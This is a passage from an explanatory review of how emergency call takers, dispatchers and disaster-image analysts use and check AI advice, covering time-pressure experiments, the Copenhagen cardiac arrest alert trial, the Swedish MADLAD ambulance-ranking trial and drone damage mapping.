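Whether to check can also differ within a single type of emergency. Suppose a man has collapsed, the software raises no alert, and there is a 2% chance that he is in cardiac arrest. If he is, one more question about his breathing finds the error 70% of the time and saves 20 points, so the expected gain from asking is 0.28 points. If the delay of a few seconds loses 0.05 points on average, the call taker should ask. A call taker might therefore reasonably act on alerts without checking them, but check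 when there is no alert.

D rises as the queue grows, because a delay affects everyone waiting. That alone can make it sensible to check less on a busy shift. A hurried check can also lead an operator to reject correct advice, so that risk belongs on the right-hand side of the rule too. Sometimes the operator can avoid the trade-off by starting the action and checking while it is under way. For example, a caller who has started compressions can stop if the patient objects.

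A pause also doesn't help if it can't reveal the missing fact. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, discuss a 2013 fire at a fertiliser facility in West, Texas. Firefighters attacked it as an ordinary structure fire, and ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and killed several of them. In hindsight, almost any delay would have been worthwhile, but Kern and colleagues point out that the visible signs suggested a routine fire, that the crews didn't know how quickly the chemical could explode, and that they had little time to assess it. No AI was involved, but if one had wrongly recommended attacking the fire, the crews would have had little chance of finding the error by looking harder at the building.

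### Experiments that vary the time

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), paid online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had its own symptoms and rules, so nobody had an advantage from experience and all the evidence was on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red when time ran out, though they could continue.

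The main results come from the second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. Participants earned half a mark for a second-best medicine.

| | Score, no timer → timer | Seconds per alien | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

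When the advice came first, the timer made people follow much more of the flawed advice, but their scores barely fell. Only 40% of the recommendations were flawed, so the rise of 18 percentage points in following them affected about seven aliens in every hundred, and half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a mark. People also worked almost twice as fast. In 20 minutes, they would treat about 29 aliens at the timed pace, compared with about 16 at the untimed pace. A service with a long queue might accept more flawed treatment in return for that speed, even though this is bad for patients whose recommendations are wrong.

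In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. Under time pressure, the rate at which they followed flawed advice rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people kept up their pace after the timer was removed, which blurred the comparison. If call takers behave the same way, habits from a busy shift could carry over into a quiet one.

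In the pathology experiment described earlier, 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*). Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with AI predictions. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when experts worked without AI. With AI, the error rose from 11.7 to 12.2, which was not a statistically significant difference.

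Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure made automation bias more severe. The evidence for that is weak because the gap is only about 1.35 times its standard error, with just 19 cases on each side and widely scattered errors.

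Their evidence that the experts relied more on the AI is better, because it uses nearly all the estimates. In a statistical model of the final answers, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that the experts' confidence hardly changed despite this greater reliance, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. That paper gives the same reliance figures as *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the experiment, so the three papers count as one result and do not replicate each other.

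Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved the combined performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. The researchers suggested using time pressure to stop people from ignoring good automation.

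Using time pressure to improve decisions would be risky in a dispatch centre, and experiments give the idea little support. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) reports luggage-screening experiments in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people working with the automated aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, a task much like choosing an ambulance. When participants had 12 seconds instead of 25, they were worse at telling good advice from bad and reported a higher workload.

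### Why the results disagree

Studies disagree partly because researchers shorten different parts of the decision. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to form an initial answer from the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion, using spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks. People generally stuck to their first answer, but were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of the time allowed for the initial answer depended on the task.

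People in a hurry may favour whichever answer is already there, which would explain why this looks like the reverse of what Swaroop's participants did when the advice came first. Accepting the machine's answer is the quickest way to finish when it is on the screen from the start, but someone who has already committed to an answer finishes sooner by ignoring the machine. Rosbach's pathologists also fit this pattern, since they had to make a fresh estimate with the AI's figure in view.

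This explanation doesn't fully fit the evidence. Swaroop's participants who answered first didn't become more dismissive of the AI under the timer. If anything, they followed slightly more of its flawed advice, though the difference was small and the timer limited both stages at once. For emergency calls, the explanation still suggests that on a busy shift, call takers may ignore an alert that arrives after they have settled on a diagnosis, and may accept a priority score without checking it if it is visible from the start.

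More time helps only if people can use it to check the advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), people predicted students' performance with AI help. Those with more time moved further from a wrong AI answer, and people with relevant knowledge were better at this. Hou and colleagues cite research in which having enough time after the advice arrives reduces blind adherence. Cao found that people followed more advice when they had longer. That is compatible with the other findings if people used the time to recognise good advice, but we can't tell from the higher rate whether they did.

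A count of errors also leaves out their size. Rosbach counted an error only when an estimate crossed a 25% threshold that matters for DNA tests, so a slip from 26% to 24% and a slip from 60% to 10% each count once. Many dispatch decisions are also either right or wrong, such as whether to send an ambulance with lights and sirens, but in others the size of the error matters. An incident commander who asks for two fire engines when the blaze needs ten has made a worse error than one who asks for eight, though each would count as one wrong decision.

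### From a countdown to a control room

The deadlines in these experiments run from a few seconds to a minute. The shortest is 4 seconds, in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), where people from a military population decided whether to launch simulated drone strikes. Participants face a fixed limit, and running out of time harms nobody. A dispatcher has no countdown for the current call but faces a growing queue, and must guess how much the delay from each extra question will harm callers who are still waiting. Rosbach and colleagues make a similar point about pathology, where pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

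Checking is also easier in the laboratory. Swaroop's participants had every fact in front of them and could prove a recommendation wrong by reading the rules. A call taker has to get contrary evidence by questioning a frightened caller, who may misunderstand the question or put the phone down to look. The laboratory participants also had frequent reminders to stay alert, because Swaroop's AI gave flawed advice 40% of the time and Rosbach's did badly on about half of the images. Operators who go weeks without seeing an error get fewer reminders, so the laboratory figures may understate how often they miss one.

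Stress differs from a shortage of time. Hou and colleagues describe research in which acute stress can sharpen people's attention if they think they can cope, but tends to damage their memory and organisation if they don't. In a simulated cardiac case, LeBlanc and colleagues found that stressed paramedics still carried out well-practised checklist actions, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards. A scripted question about breathing would therefore probably hold up better under stress than a general instruction to stay critical of the software. The findings also suggest that stress could make it harder to notice when a transcript differs from what the caller said, because this depends on memory.

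Interruptions probably make this worse. A call taker who turns away to answer a radio message has to remember afterwards which parts of the record came from the caller and which from the software. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that competing tasks leave people with less mental capacity to decide whether to rely on a machine, so they fall back on intuition. Swaroop's and Rosbach's experiments can't measure the effect of interruptions, because participants worked through one case at a time on a web page.

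Relying on intuition does not necessarily make experts' decisions worse. Kern and colleagues describe how experienced fire officers recognise a familiar pattern, take the first plausible plan and mentally simulate it instead of comparing alternatives. Nobody has that kind of experience with alien medicine. In Rosbach's study, pathologists with more years in the job relied on the AI less. But an officer who has a machine's plan on the screen might take it as the first plausible one, and then their mental simulation is the only check on it.

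Simulators could test this with real crews. EMERDEC, the project that Kern and colleagues work on, uses virtual-reality incidents from a platform that fire services already use for command training, and records officers' heart rate and gaze. A researcher could plant wrong advice in such an incident and vary the radio traffic as well as the deadline.

For now, the laboratory results are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. They also leave out staffing, which all the dispatchers Jamtli and colleagues interviewed described as insufficient. Centres that adopt AI because they are short of staff are likely to have the longest queues and the least time to check the software's output.

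## How dispatchers responded to AI alerts and rankings in two live trials

Both randomised trials in Lee and colleagues' review involved real emergencies. In Copenhagen, software analysed calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests, but the alerts made no measurable difference to what dispatchers did. In central Sweden, software ranked patients who were waiting for the same ambulance. Dispatchers followed the ranking four times out of five, and would have done better still by following it every time.

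### The alert in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency medical service handles about 130,000 calls a year. Nurses and paramedics answer them after six weeks of training, and the same person questions the caller and decides what to send. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested the alert there from September 2018 to December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021).

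*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes the software's two stages. One neural network turned the call into text, and a classifier then estimated how likely a cardiac arrest was. The software updated the estimate every second, using everything said so far. In a hypothetical call, the estimate might be 2% when a caller says her husband has fallen, 15% when she adds that he won't wake up, and 60% when she describes odd, widely spaced gasps. With a 50% threshold, the third remark would trigger the alert. A lower threshold would trigger it earlier in the call. Long calls are more likely to cause a false alarm, because the estimate only has to cross the threshold once.

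The alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen but didn't interrupt other work. It read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to MedPath's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, a copy of the trial's registration. The alert gave no reasons. A dispatcher could ignore it or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a second vehicle with a physician on board.

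When a call crossed the threshold, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. In the control group, the system suppressed the alert but recorded when it would have appeared. To the dispatcher, a control call looked the same as one that never crossed the threshold. Blomberg and colleagues could therefore compare what dispatchers did after that point in a call, with and without the alert.

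The software flagged 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of them. Most of these were not cardiac arrests, so the researchers removed them from the main analysis. They also removed repeat calls about the same incident and calls in which someone had started compressions before phoning, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
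| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Compression instructions given | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a suppressed one. This two-second gap is the clearest sign that the alert had little effect, since it should have been much larger if many dispatchers had been acting on the alert.

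The result for recognition is less conclusive. Given these counts, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Dispatchers without the alert missed 9.5% of these arrests, so a gain of 7 points would mean that the alert helped dispatchers recognize most of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

### What it would have cost to obey every alert

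On its own, the software was better than the dispatchers at finding arrests, but it raised far more false alarms. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed arrests. Its sensitivity was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, and its specificity was 97.4%, compared with 99.6%. Multiplying these percentages out gives approximate counts:

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
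| Arrests found, out of 1,110 | 944 | 860 |
| Arrests missed | 166 | 250 |
| False alarms, out of 167,939 other calls | 4,366 | 672 |

These counts match the software's positive predictive value of 17.8%, compared with 55.8% for dispatchers. The software found 84 more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but it also raised about 3,700 more false alarms, or 44 for each additional arrest.

Raising the threshold would improve the ratio, but arrests are so rare that the false-alarm rate would have to fall sharply. For half of its alerts to be true while it still found 944 arrests, the software could raise only 944 false alarms. That is less than 0.6% of other calls, down from 2.6% and close to the dispatchers' own rate. In practice, a higher threshold would also miss some of the 944 arrests.

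Most alerts for real arrests also gave dispatchers no new information. Dispatchers recognised 600 of the 654 arrests in the trial, missing 22 in the alert group and 32 in the control group. If dispatchers had seen and followed every alert, they would have recognised all 54 missed arrests, and they would have recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner on average.

The service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac arrest response, a rise of 2.7% on the 56,449 it dispatched. That is fewer than the 4,283 false alerts in the trial, because nearly two thirds of those calls received a full response anyway. The increase equals 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised.

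The 17.8% includes all the obvious arrests, so an alert is less likely to be right when the dispatcher has already decided that the patient isn't in cardiac arrest. When alerts contradicted the dispatcher, roughly 54 were right and roughly 1,519 were wrong, so only about 3% were right. (The figure is approximate because some of the 54 patients may have been sent a full response for another reason.) Ignoring the alert was therefore much less careless than the headline sensitivity suggests.

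A 3% chance of cardiac arrest can still justify sending an ambulance. *Saving cardiac arrest patient lives with artificial intelligence* (Safer Care Victoria, 2020) reports that survival is below 1% when the call taker doesn't identify the arrest and nobody gives CPR. *Race against time* (Byrsell, 2024) reports that 12% of all patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital in Sweden survived in 2022. If recognition had raised survival from 1% to 12% for all 54 patients, about six more would have lived, or one for every 250 extra ambulances. This estimate is generous because some callers give CPR without instructions and others can't or won't do it. It also leaves out the harm to anyone who waited longer while an ambulance attended a false alarm.

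The protocol made this trade-off harsher than necessary. As Blomberg and colleagues describe it, dispatchers could only ignore the alert or send a full response. Even a 3% chance of an arrest would justify asking one more question about the patient's breathing.

### A gain that the trial could not have found

Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points in recognition, the gap their earlier study had found between the software and dispatchers. They calculated that this required 356 arrests in each group. But dispatchers in the control group recognised 90.5% of arrests without alerts, so even correcting every mistake could have raised recognition by only 9.5 points.

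An alert helps only when the software detects a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher would miss, so it was a mistake to treat the software's lead over dispatchers as the amount by which it could help them. The trial included only arrests that the software detected. These were probably easier for people to recognise too, which would explain why the control group recognised a much higher share than the 77.5% that dispatchers recognised across all arrests.

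The software analysed the dispatcher's questions as well as the caller's answers, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on explainability that uses the Copenhagen tool as its example. It was therefore not a fully independent second opinion. If the dispatcher never asked about breathing, the software might have had no answer to analyse.

A more realistic goal would have been to catch half of the cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed. That would have raised recognition by less than 5 percentage points, and a trial of this size would have had roughly a one in three chance of failing to detect the improvement.

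The same alert could plausibly help more in centres that recognise fewer cardiac arrests, though their staff would have to respond to it. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier review in which call takers recognised 79% of arrests overall, with results ranging from 46% to 98%.

### False alarms and silence

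Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that more training might have helped. They reported no interviews that would explain why dispatchers did not comply.

False alarms may explain why dispatchers hesitate to act on alerts. Each one takes some of a dispatcher's attention and adds a reason to doubt the next. After enough of them, a dispatcher may reasonably wait for the caller to confirm what the alert suggests, and by then the alert is no longer needed. People often call this alert fatigue, but the term covers both exhaustion from constant alarms and a learned belief that the alarms are usually wrong.

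The alerts are unlikely to have exhausted dispatchers in Copenhagen, because the system displayed only 2,581 in 487 days, or about five a day across the whole centre, four of them false. Dispatchers more likely disbelieved the alerts, because they had so few chances to see an alert correct a mistake. At the control group's error rate, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group on their own. An alert that could correct a mistake therefore appeared about once every 16 days across the entire staff. Many dispatchers may never have seen one, and those who did may not have learned what the paramedics found. This doesn't prove that false alarms caused the poor response, because Blomberg and colleagues didn't report whether the response got worse over the 16 months.

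Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished between acting on an alert and assuming that all is well when there is none. False alarms mainly give people a reason to stop acting on alerts, while missed emergencies give them a reason to stop making that assumption. A dispatcher who ignores alerts can therefore still rely too much on the system when it gives no alert.

The Copenhagen software was much more reliable when it gave no alert than when it gave one. About one call in 150 was a cardiac arrest, but among calls without an alert the rate was about one in 1,000. A dispatcher who assumed that no alert meant no arrest would therefore have been right 99.9% of the time. That assumption would still have been dangerous, because 166 of the calls without an alert were arrests.

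The trial couldn't show whether dispatchers became less vigilant when the software gave no alert, because it compared only calls that triggered one. Dispatchers also had little reason to find the absence of an alert reassuring, since the trial withheld half of the alerts by design and overloaded servers caused the software to miss a quarter of all calls. They would have more reason if a service adopted the tool after the trial, showed every alert and fixed the servers, so that service would face a risk of reduced vigilance that the trial didn't measure.

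### What later work on cardiac arrest alerts found

Copenhagen did adopt the alert. Region Hovedstaden's *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalogue of the regional authority's AI projects, describes it as a permanent part of decision support, under a heading about AI saving more lives. Freddy Lippert, who directed the emergency service and co-authored the trial, says in the catalogue that the software makes it possible to recognise 10% more cardiac arrests. That is roughly the software's lead over dispatchers when each worked alone. The trial found no such gain when dispatchers used the software, and did not show that it saved lives.

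In a later audit, *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), trained reviewers examined calls from the trial period that the software had got wrong. Among the cardiac arrests the software missed, 31% of calls included a description of a completely different condition, 28% included a report of normal breathing and 23% involved a language barrier.

These problems also mislead people. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that studies of call takers most often described breathing as the obstacle to recognizing cardiac arrest. Between 30% and 60% of patients in cardiac arrest gasp, which callers may describe as snoring or weak breathing. Language barriers and a caller's wrong diagnosis also delayed recognition. Retraining the software on more calls of the same kind may therefore raise its sensitivity without helping it detect many more of the arrests that dispatchers miss.

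Some false alarms had a reasonable basis. In 28% of them, the caller had reported that the patient was unconscious, which is an emergency whatever the cause. In another 13%, the software had correctly detected that the heart had stopped, but the patient showed signs of irreversible death. An alert doesn't help a dispatcher who has just heard that the body is cold. A version that recognised irreversible death could remove about one false alarm in eight without missing any patient who could be saved.

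Byrsell's Swedish evaluation tested a similar tool on recordings of 851 cardiac arrest calls. The software recognised 86% of the arrests and dispatchers 84%, so the difference was mainly in speed. Within the first minute, the software had recognised 305 arrests (36%) and dispatchers 213 (25%). When both recognised an arrest, the software was 28 seconds faster on average. M3 India's *Machine learning can support dispatchers* (2021), a summary of the published study, adds that a service could choose between settings with different false-alarm rates, in effect moving the threshold.

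Dispatchers in Byrsell's study did not see the software's output. A 28-second lead helps only if the dispatcher acts on the alert when it appears, and in Copenhagen a lead of about 20 seconds brought no benefit.

Changing how dispatchers work may be more effective than AI alerts. Byrsell also compared calls before and after Swedish dispatchers received training and a new decision support system called STEP. Among cardiac arrests that a dispatcher could have recognised from the call, the share recognised rose from 85% to 92%, and the share of calls with dispatcher-guided compressions rose from 61% to 75%. However, the median time to send an ambulance also rose, from 88 to 110 seconds. The gains were larger than any seen with the Copenhagen alert, but this comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed.

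*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan to interview people in and around the Welsh ambulance service about a cardiac arrest alert and to build a safety case, a structured argument that the alert is safe to use. Two of the six authors worked for Corti, the company that developed the Copenhagen software with the emergency service. Interviews could help explain why dispatchers dismiss alerts, but they can't show how often this happens.

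### The Australian trial with no published result

A third trial could have resolved some of this uncertainty. Ambulance Victoria, Monash University and the state's emergency call service developed AIDE, an alert for Australian emergency call takers. In April 2022, Australia's Heart Foundation described the project as a randomised controlled trial and said that call takers in Victoria had historically missed more than 20% of cardiac arrests.

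Safer Care Victoria's project page, *Artificial intelligence in cardiac arrest*, lists AIDE as completed. It was last updated in August 2021, when final outcomes were expected by March 2022. The page also mentions encouraging early results, but these seem to describe how quickly the software identified arrests, and the Copenhagen trial showed that this can be a poor guide to what call takers will do.

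The AIDE results don't appear to have been published. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the medical literature up to June 2024 and found only the Copenhagen trial. Lee and colleagues didn't find AIDE either when they searched two years later, and Ambulance Victoria's *Our research*, which covers the service's highlights from July 2024 to June 2025, doesn't mention it. Neither review covered unpublished reports, so the results may still exist. Trials without a clear benefit are more likely to go unpublished, but a project can also stall because of money, staffing or technical trouble, and nothing public indicates which happened here.

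### The ranking in Sweden

The Swedish trial, MADLAD, dealt with ambulance shortages, when a dispatcher must choose which of two or more waiting patients gets the next free ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues ran the trial in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024, and a second centre in Västmanland joined for the last six months (*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, 2026). At each centre, two or three nurses answer calls and set priorities, and a separate dispatcher assigns the ambulances.

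The trial included only adults whom a nurse had judged to need an ambulance without lights and sirens. This limited the harm that bad advice could do. It also made choosing between patients hard, since they were all in the same broad category.

The software used the patient's age, sex and location, the answers recorded during the call, and the nurse's typed notes. It used these to predict four outcomes: whether the ambulance crew would find abnormal breathing, circulation or consciousness; whether they would drive to hospital with lights and sirens; whether they would give treatment; and whether the patient would be admitted within 72 hours or die within 30 days. It combined the four predictions into one risk score, giving the first the most weight.

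When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients and pressed a button to compare them. The server assigned each comparison at random to one of two groups. In the control group, it calculated the patients' scores but kept them hidden. In the other group, it marked the patient with the highest score. The mark was red if the software's confidence was high and orange if it was lower, and clicking it showed more detail. In both groups, the dispatcher sent the ambulance after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls.

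Spangler and colleagues judged these choices using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals calculate from breathing, pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs. They counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS when the crew took the first measurements. Ties counted as correct.

Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations with the ranking and 62.5% of 585 without it. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63), so the result is only just statistically significant. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers beat chance by only about 7 points without the ranking, and the ranking added about 6 more.

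The trial measured vital signs and didn't establish whether patients were better off. The average NEWS gap between the patient who went first and those who waited grew from 0.62 to 1.08 points, on a scale that runs to 20, but the increase was not statistically significant. A second measure, based on the care that ambulance crews and hospitals later gave, improved from 63.0% to 69.6%.

### When dispatchers overrode the ranking

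Dispatchers who could see the ranking sent the ambulance to the software's first choice 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for control dispatchers, who couldn't see it. The ranking therefore changed at least 27 of every 100 decisions, and led to about 6 more correct choices per 100.

Always following the software would have been correct 72.2% of the time, or 3.9 points more often than what dispatchers actually did. The two differ only in the 19.1% of situations in which dispatchers overrode the ranking, so the whole loss must come from those overrides:

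(72.2 − 68.3) ÷ 0.191 ≈ 20 percentage points

For every 100 overrides, the software's choice would have been correct about 20 more times than the dispatchers'. With only about 126 overrides, chance could have shifted this figure by 15 points or more in either direction. NEWS may also miss good reasons for an override, such as something a nurse heard in a patient's voice. Distance and conditions at the scene should not explain many of the overrides, because dispatchers were supposed to leave out of the trial any situation that those factors would decide.

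The dispatchers don't seem to have been good at telling when the software was wrong. Most comparisons were between two patients, so if one choice was wrong, the other was usually right. On that assumption, the published percentages imply that dispatchers followed a little over 80% of the software's correct choices and roughly three quarters of its wrong ones. This rough reconstruction suggests that the same group of dispatchers relied on the software too much in some cases and too little in others. Following every recommendation would have been better only because the software was right much more often than it was wrong.

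Dispatchers hardly used the colour of the mark, which should have helped them judge the software's recommendations. The software's choice was correct in 78.5% of situations with a red mark and 67.4% of those with an orange one, but dispatchers followed 81.7% of the red recommendations and 80.3% of the orange ones.

Spangler and colleagues also calculated that dispatchers would have been correct 71.8% of the time if they had followed every red recommendation and otherwise decided as they did. That recovers 3.5 of the 3.9 points lost to overrides. Almost all the loss came from rejecting red recommendations, in only about 50 situations, and overriding orange ones made almost no difference. The dispatchers may have thought red meant a sicker patient rather than a more certain prediction, or they may have stopped noticing the colour. The researchers didn't ask them, and experiments elsewhere on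 confidence displays have had mixed results.

### How far to trust the Swedish result

Lee and colleagues rated MADLAD at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial one level lower, at "some concerns". Spangler and colleagues had planned to include 1,500 situations in MADLAD but stopped at 1,245 because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis. Stopping for a reason unrelated to the results is less worrying than stopping because they look good, but the trial had less statistical power than planned.

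Dispatchers also seem to have tried to get around the randomisation. They could see when the software had given them no advice, and could press the button again. The researchers had expected this and programmed the server to keep the same patients in the same group, but adding another patient to a comparison randomised it again. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because the dispatcher ran another with the same patients before sending an ambulance. Of these, 200 had started in the control group, which is more than chance would easily explain. The final groups were also uneven, at 585 and 660. Patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, so the effect on the results may be small, but it remains possible that dispatchers tried again mainly when the choice was difficult.

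The repeated attempts suggest that dispatchers didn't distrust the software, since people don't usually request a tool's output twice if they distrust it.

Some vital signs were missing, so the researchers filled the gaps with plausible values drawn partly at random. They acknowledge that changing the random seed, the number that starts this process, can make the main result non-significant. The reasonable reading is that the ranking probably helped by a few points, and that the p-value of 0.047 adds little support for this conclusion.

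The analyses of overrides and speed are weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers decided on them after the trial, as they did with the combined rule for red and orange marks. The median time from the comparison to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the ranking and 202 seconds without it. Dispatchers may have settled arguments faster with the software, or they may have talked less to the nurses once they had an answer on the screen. Two minutes hardly matter for patients at low risk, but a shorter conversation leaves less chance to catch a mistake.

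Compliance may have declined over time. The odds that a dispatcher followed the ranking fell by about 2% a month, but Spangler and colleagues treated this as no evidence of a change because the p-value was 0.07. At that rate, the odds would roughly halve over nearly four years, lowering compliance from about 86% to 75%. Such a decline would matter to any service planning to use a similar tool for years, but the trial was too small to confirm or rule it out.

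### Why the advice worked in one place and not the other

Spangler and colleagues contrast their result with Copenhagen's and argue that dispatchers need more trust in such tools. The results do differ, but the usual description exaggerates the difference because the two trials measured different things. Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests for which they saw an alert, so by the Swedish measure they agreed with correct advice more often than the Swedish dispatchers did. In most of these cases, they would have reached the same conclusion without the alert. A fairer comparison is the share of disagreements that the advice removed in each trial.

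| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software, advice hidden | 90.5% | 54.0% |
| Agreed with the software, advice shown | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| Share of disagreements removed | 27% | 58% |
| How often the advice was right | 17.8% of alerts | 72.2% of rankings |
| Cost of following it | An extra ambulance and a physician | A longer wait for another patient |
| When it appeared | During the call, unasked | After the calls, at the press of a button |

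The first three rows for Copenhagen cover only real arrests. The 27% is also very uncertain and could be zero.

The main reason for the difference is probably how often the advice was right when it contradicted the dispatcher. In Copenhagen, such an alert had roughly a 3% chance of being right, while in Sweden the software was right in well over half of the disagreements. The Copenhagen dispatchers had also spoken to the caller and were usually correct, whereas the Swedish dispatchers were choosing between patients they hadn't spoken to, and their unaided choices were not much better than chance. Dispatchers in both places may have given the advice about as much weight as their experience of it justified.

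The consequences of a mistake also differed. A Copenhagen dispatcher who acted on a false alert sent two vehicles to someone who didn't need them. In Sweden, one ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway, so following the software used no extra resources, and dispatchers didn't have to justify it to a supervisor.

Timing probably also contributed. The Copenhagen alerts arrived while dispatchers were listening, typing and forming a view of the case, and laboratory studies suggest that people under pressure tend to stick with an answer they have already reached. The Swedish dispatchers had no caller on the line and had asked for the comparison. Having to ask may also have selected for willing users, because a dispatcher who was sure of the right choice had no need to press the button. The trial compared 4,207 patients, while 12,650 eligible patients waited more than half an hour for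 an ambulance to be sent, so dispatchers seem not to have used the tool in many situations where they could have.

The trials differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed. A centre could learn more by keeping the Copenhagen software and changing one thing at a time, such as raising the threshold for some calls or replacing the instruction to send a full response with a prompt to ask about breathing once more. That would be a better use of the next trial than training dispatchers to trust the existing alert. When an alert conflicts with a dispatcher's judgement, it is wrong about 28 times for each time it is right, and dispatchers trained to follow it would also have to learn to stay vigilant when no alert appears.

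## How analysts check AI readings of disaster images

Analysts who check AI readings of disaster images often look only at the parts the software has marked. They can catch false alarms this way, but not a damaged house, a column of smoke or a lost hiker that the software left unmarked. A dispatcher whose software fails to flag a cardiac arrest is still talking to the caller and may hear that something is wrong, whereas an analyst studying pictures of a flooded town has nobody to question.

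### Building damage maps

At recent US disasters, drone teams delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the experts on the scene could examine. Damage-mapping software goes through such images building by building. Many satellite systems compare an image from before the disaster with one from after it. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, describe a drone system that needs only the later image and a set of existing building outlines. They ran it for Florida's emergency managers after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, and know of no earlier drone system of this kind in operational use. It works in four steps:

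1. A drone photographs the area, and mapping software stitches the photographs into one large image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
2. The researchers lay the building outlines over that image.
3. The model assigns a damage class to each pixel, then combines the pixels inside each outline into one class for the building.
4. The researchers inspect the results and send them to emergency managers.

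The classes are no damage, minor damage (missing roof tiles, for example), major damage (a partly collapsed wall or roof) and destroyed. A fifth class covers outlines with no obvious building inside.

The model took about 18 minutes to assess 415 buildings, or 2.6 seconds each. But the images took about a day to reach the researchers because the drone teams had poor connections and more urgent work, so a faster model would hardly have helped.

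Manzini and colleagues had tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data. Its macro F1 score was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Macro F1 gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, so the score doesn't mean that the model classified 55% of the buildings correctly. The researchers have not published an accuracy figure for the two hurricanes.

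The human review caught one serious failure. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*, explain that the drone team at Dekle Beach shrank its image to send it over a weak connection. Each pixel then covered 25 centimetres of ground instead of the usual two to five. The researchers judged the model's labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-size image, 82.6% of the labels changed.

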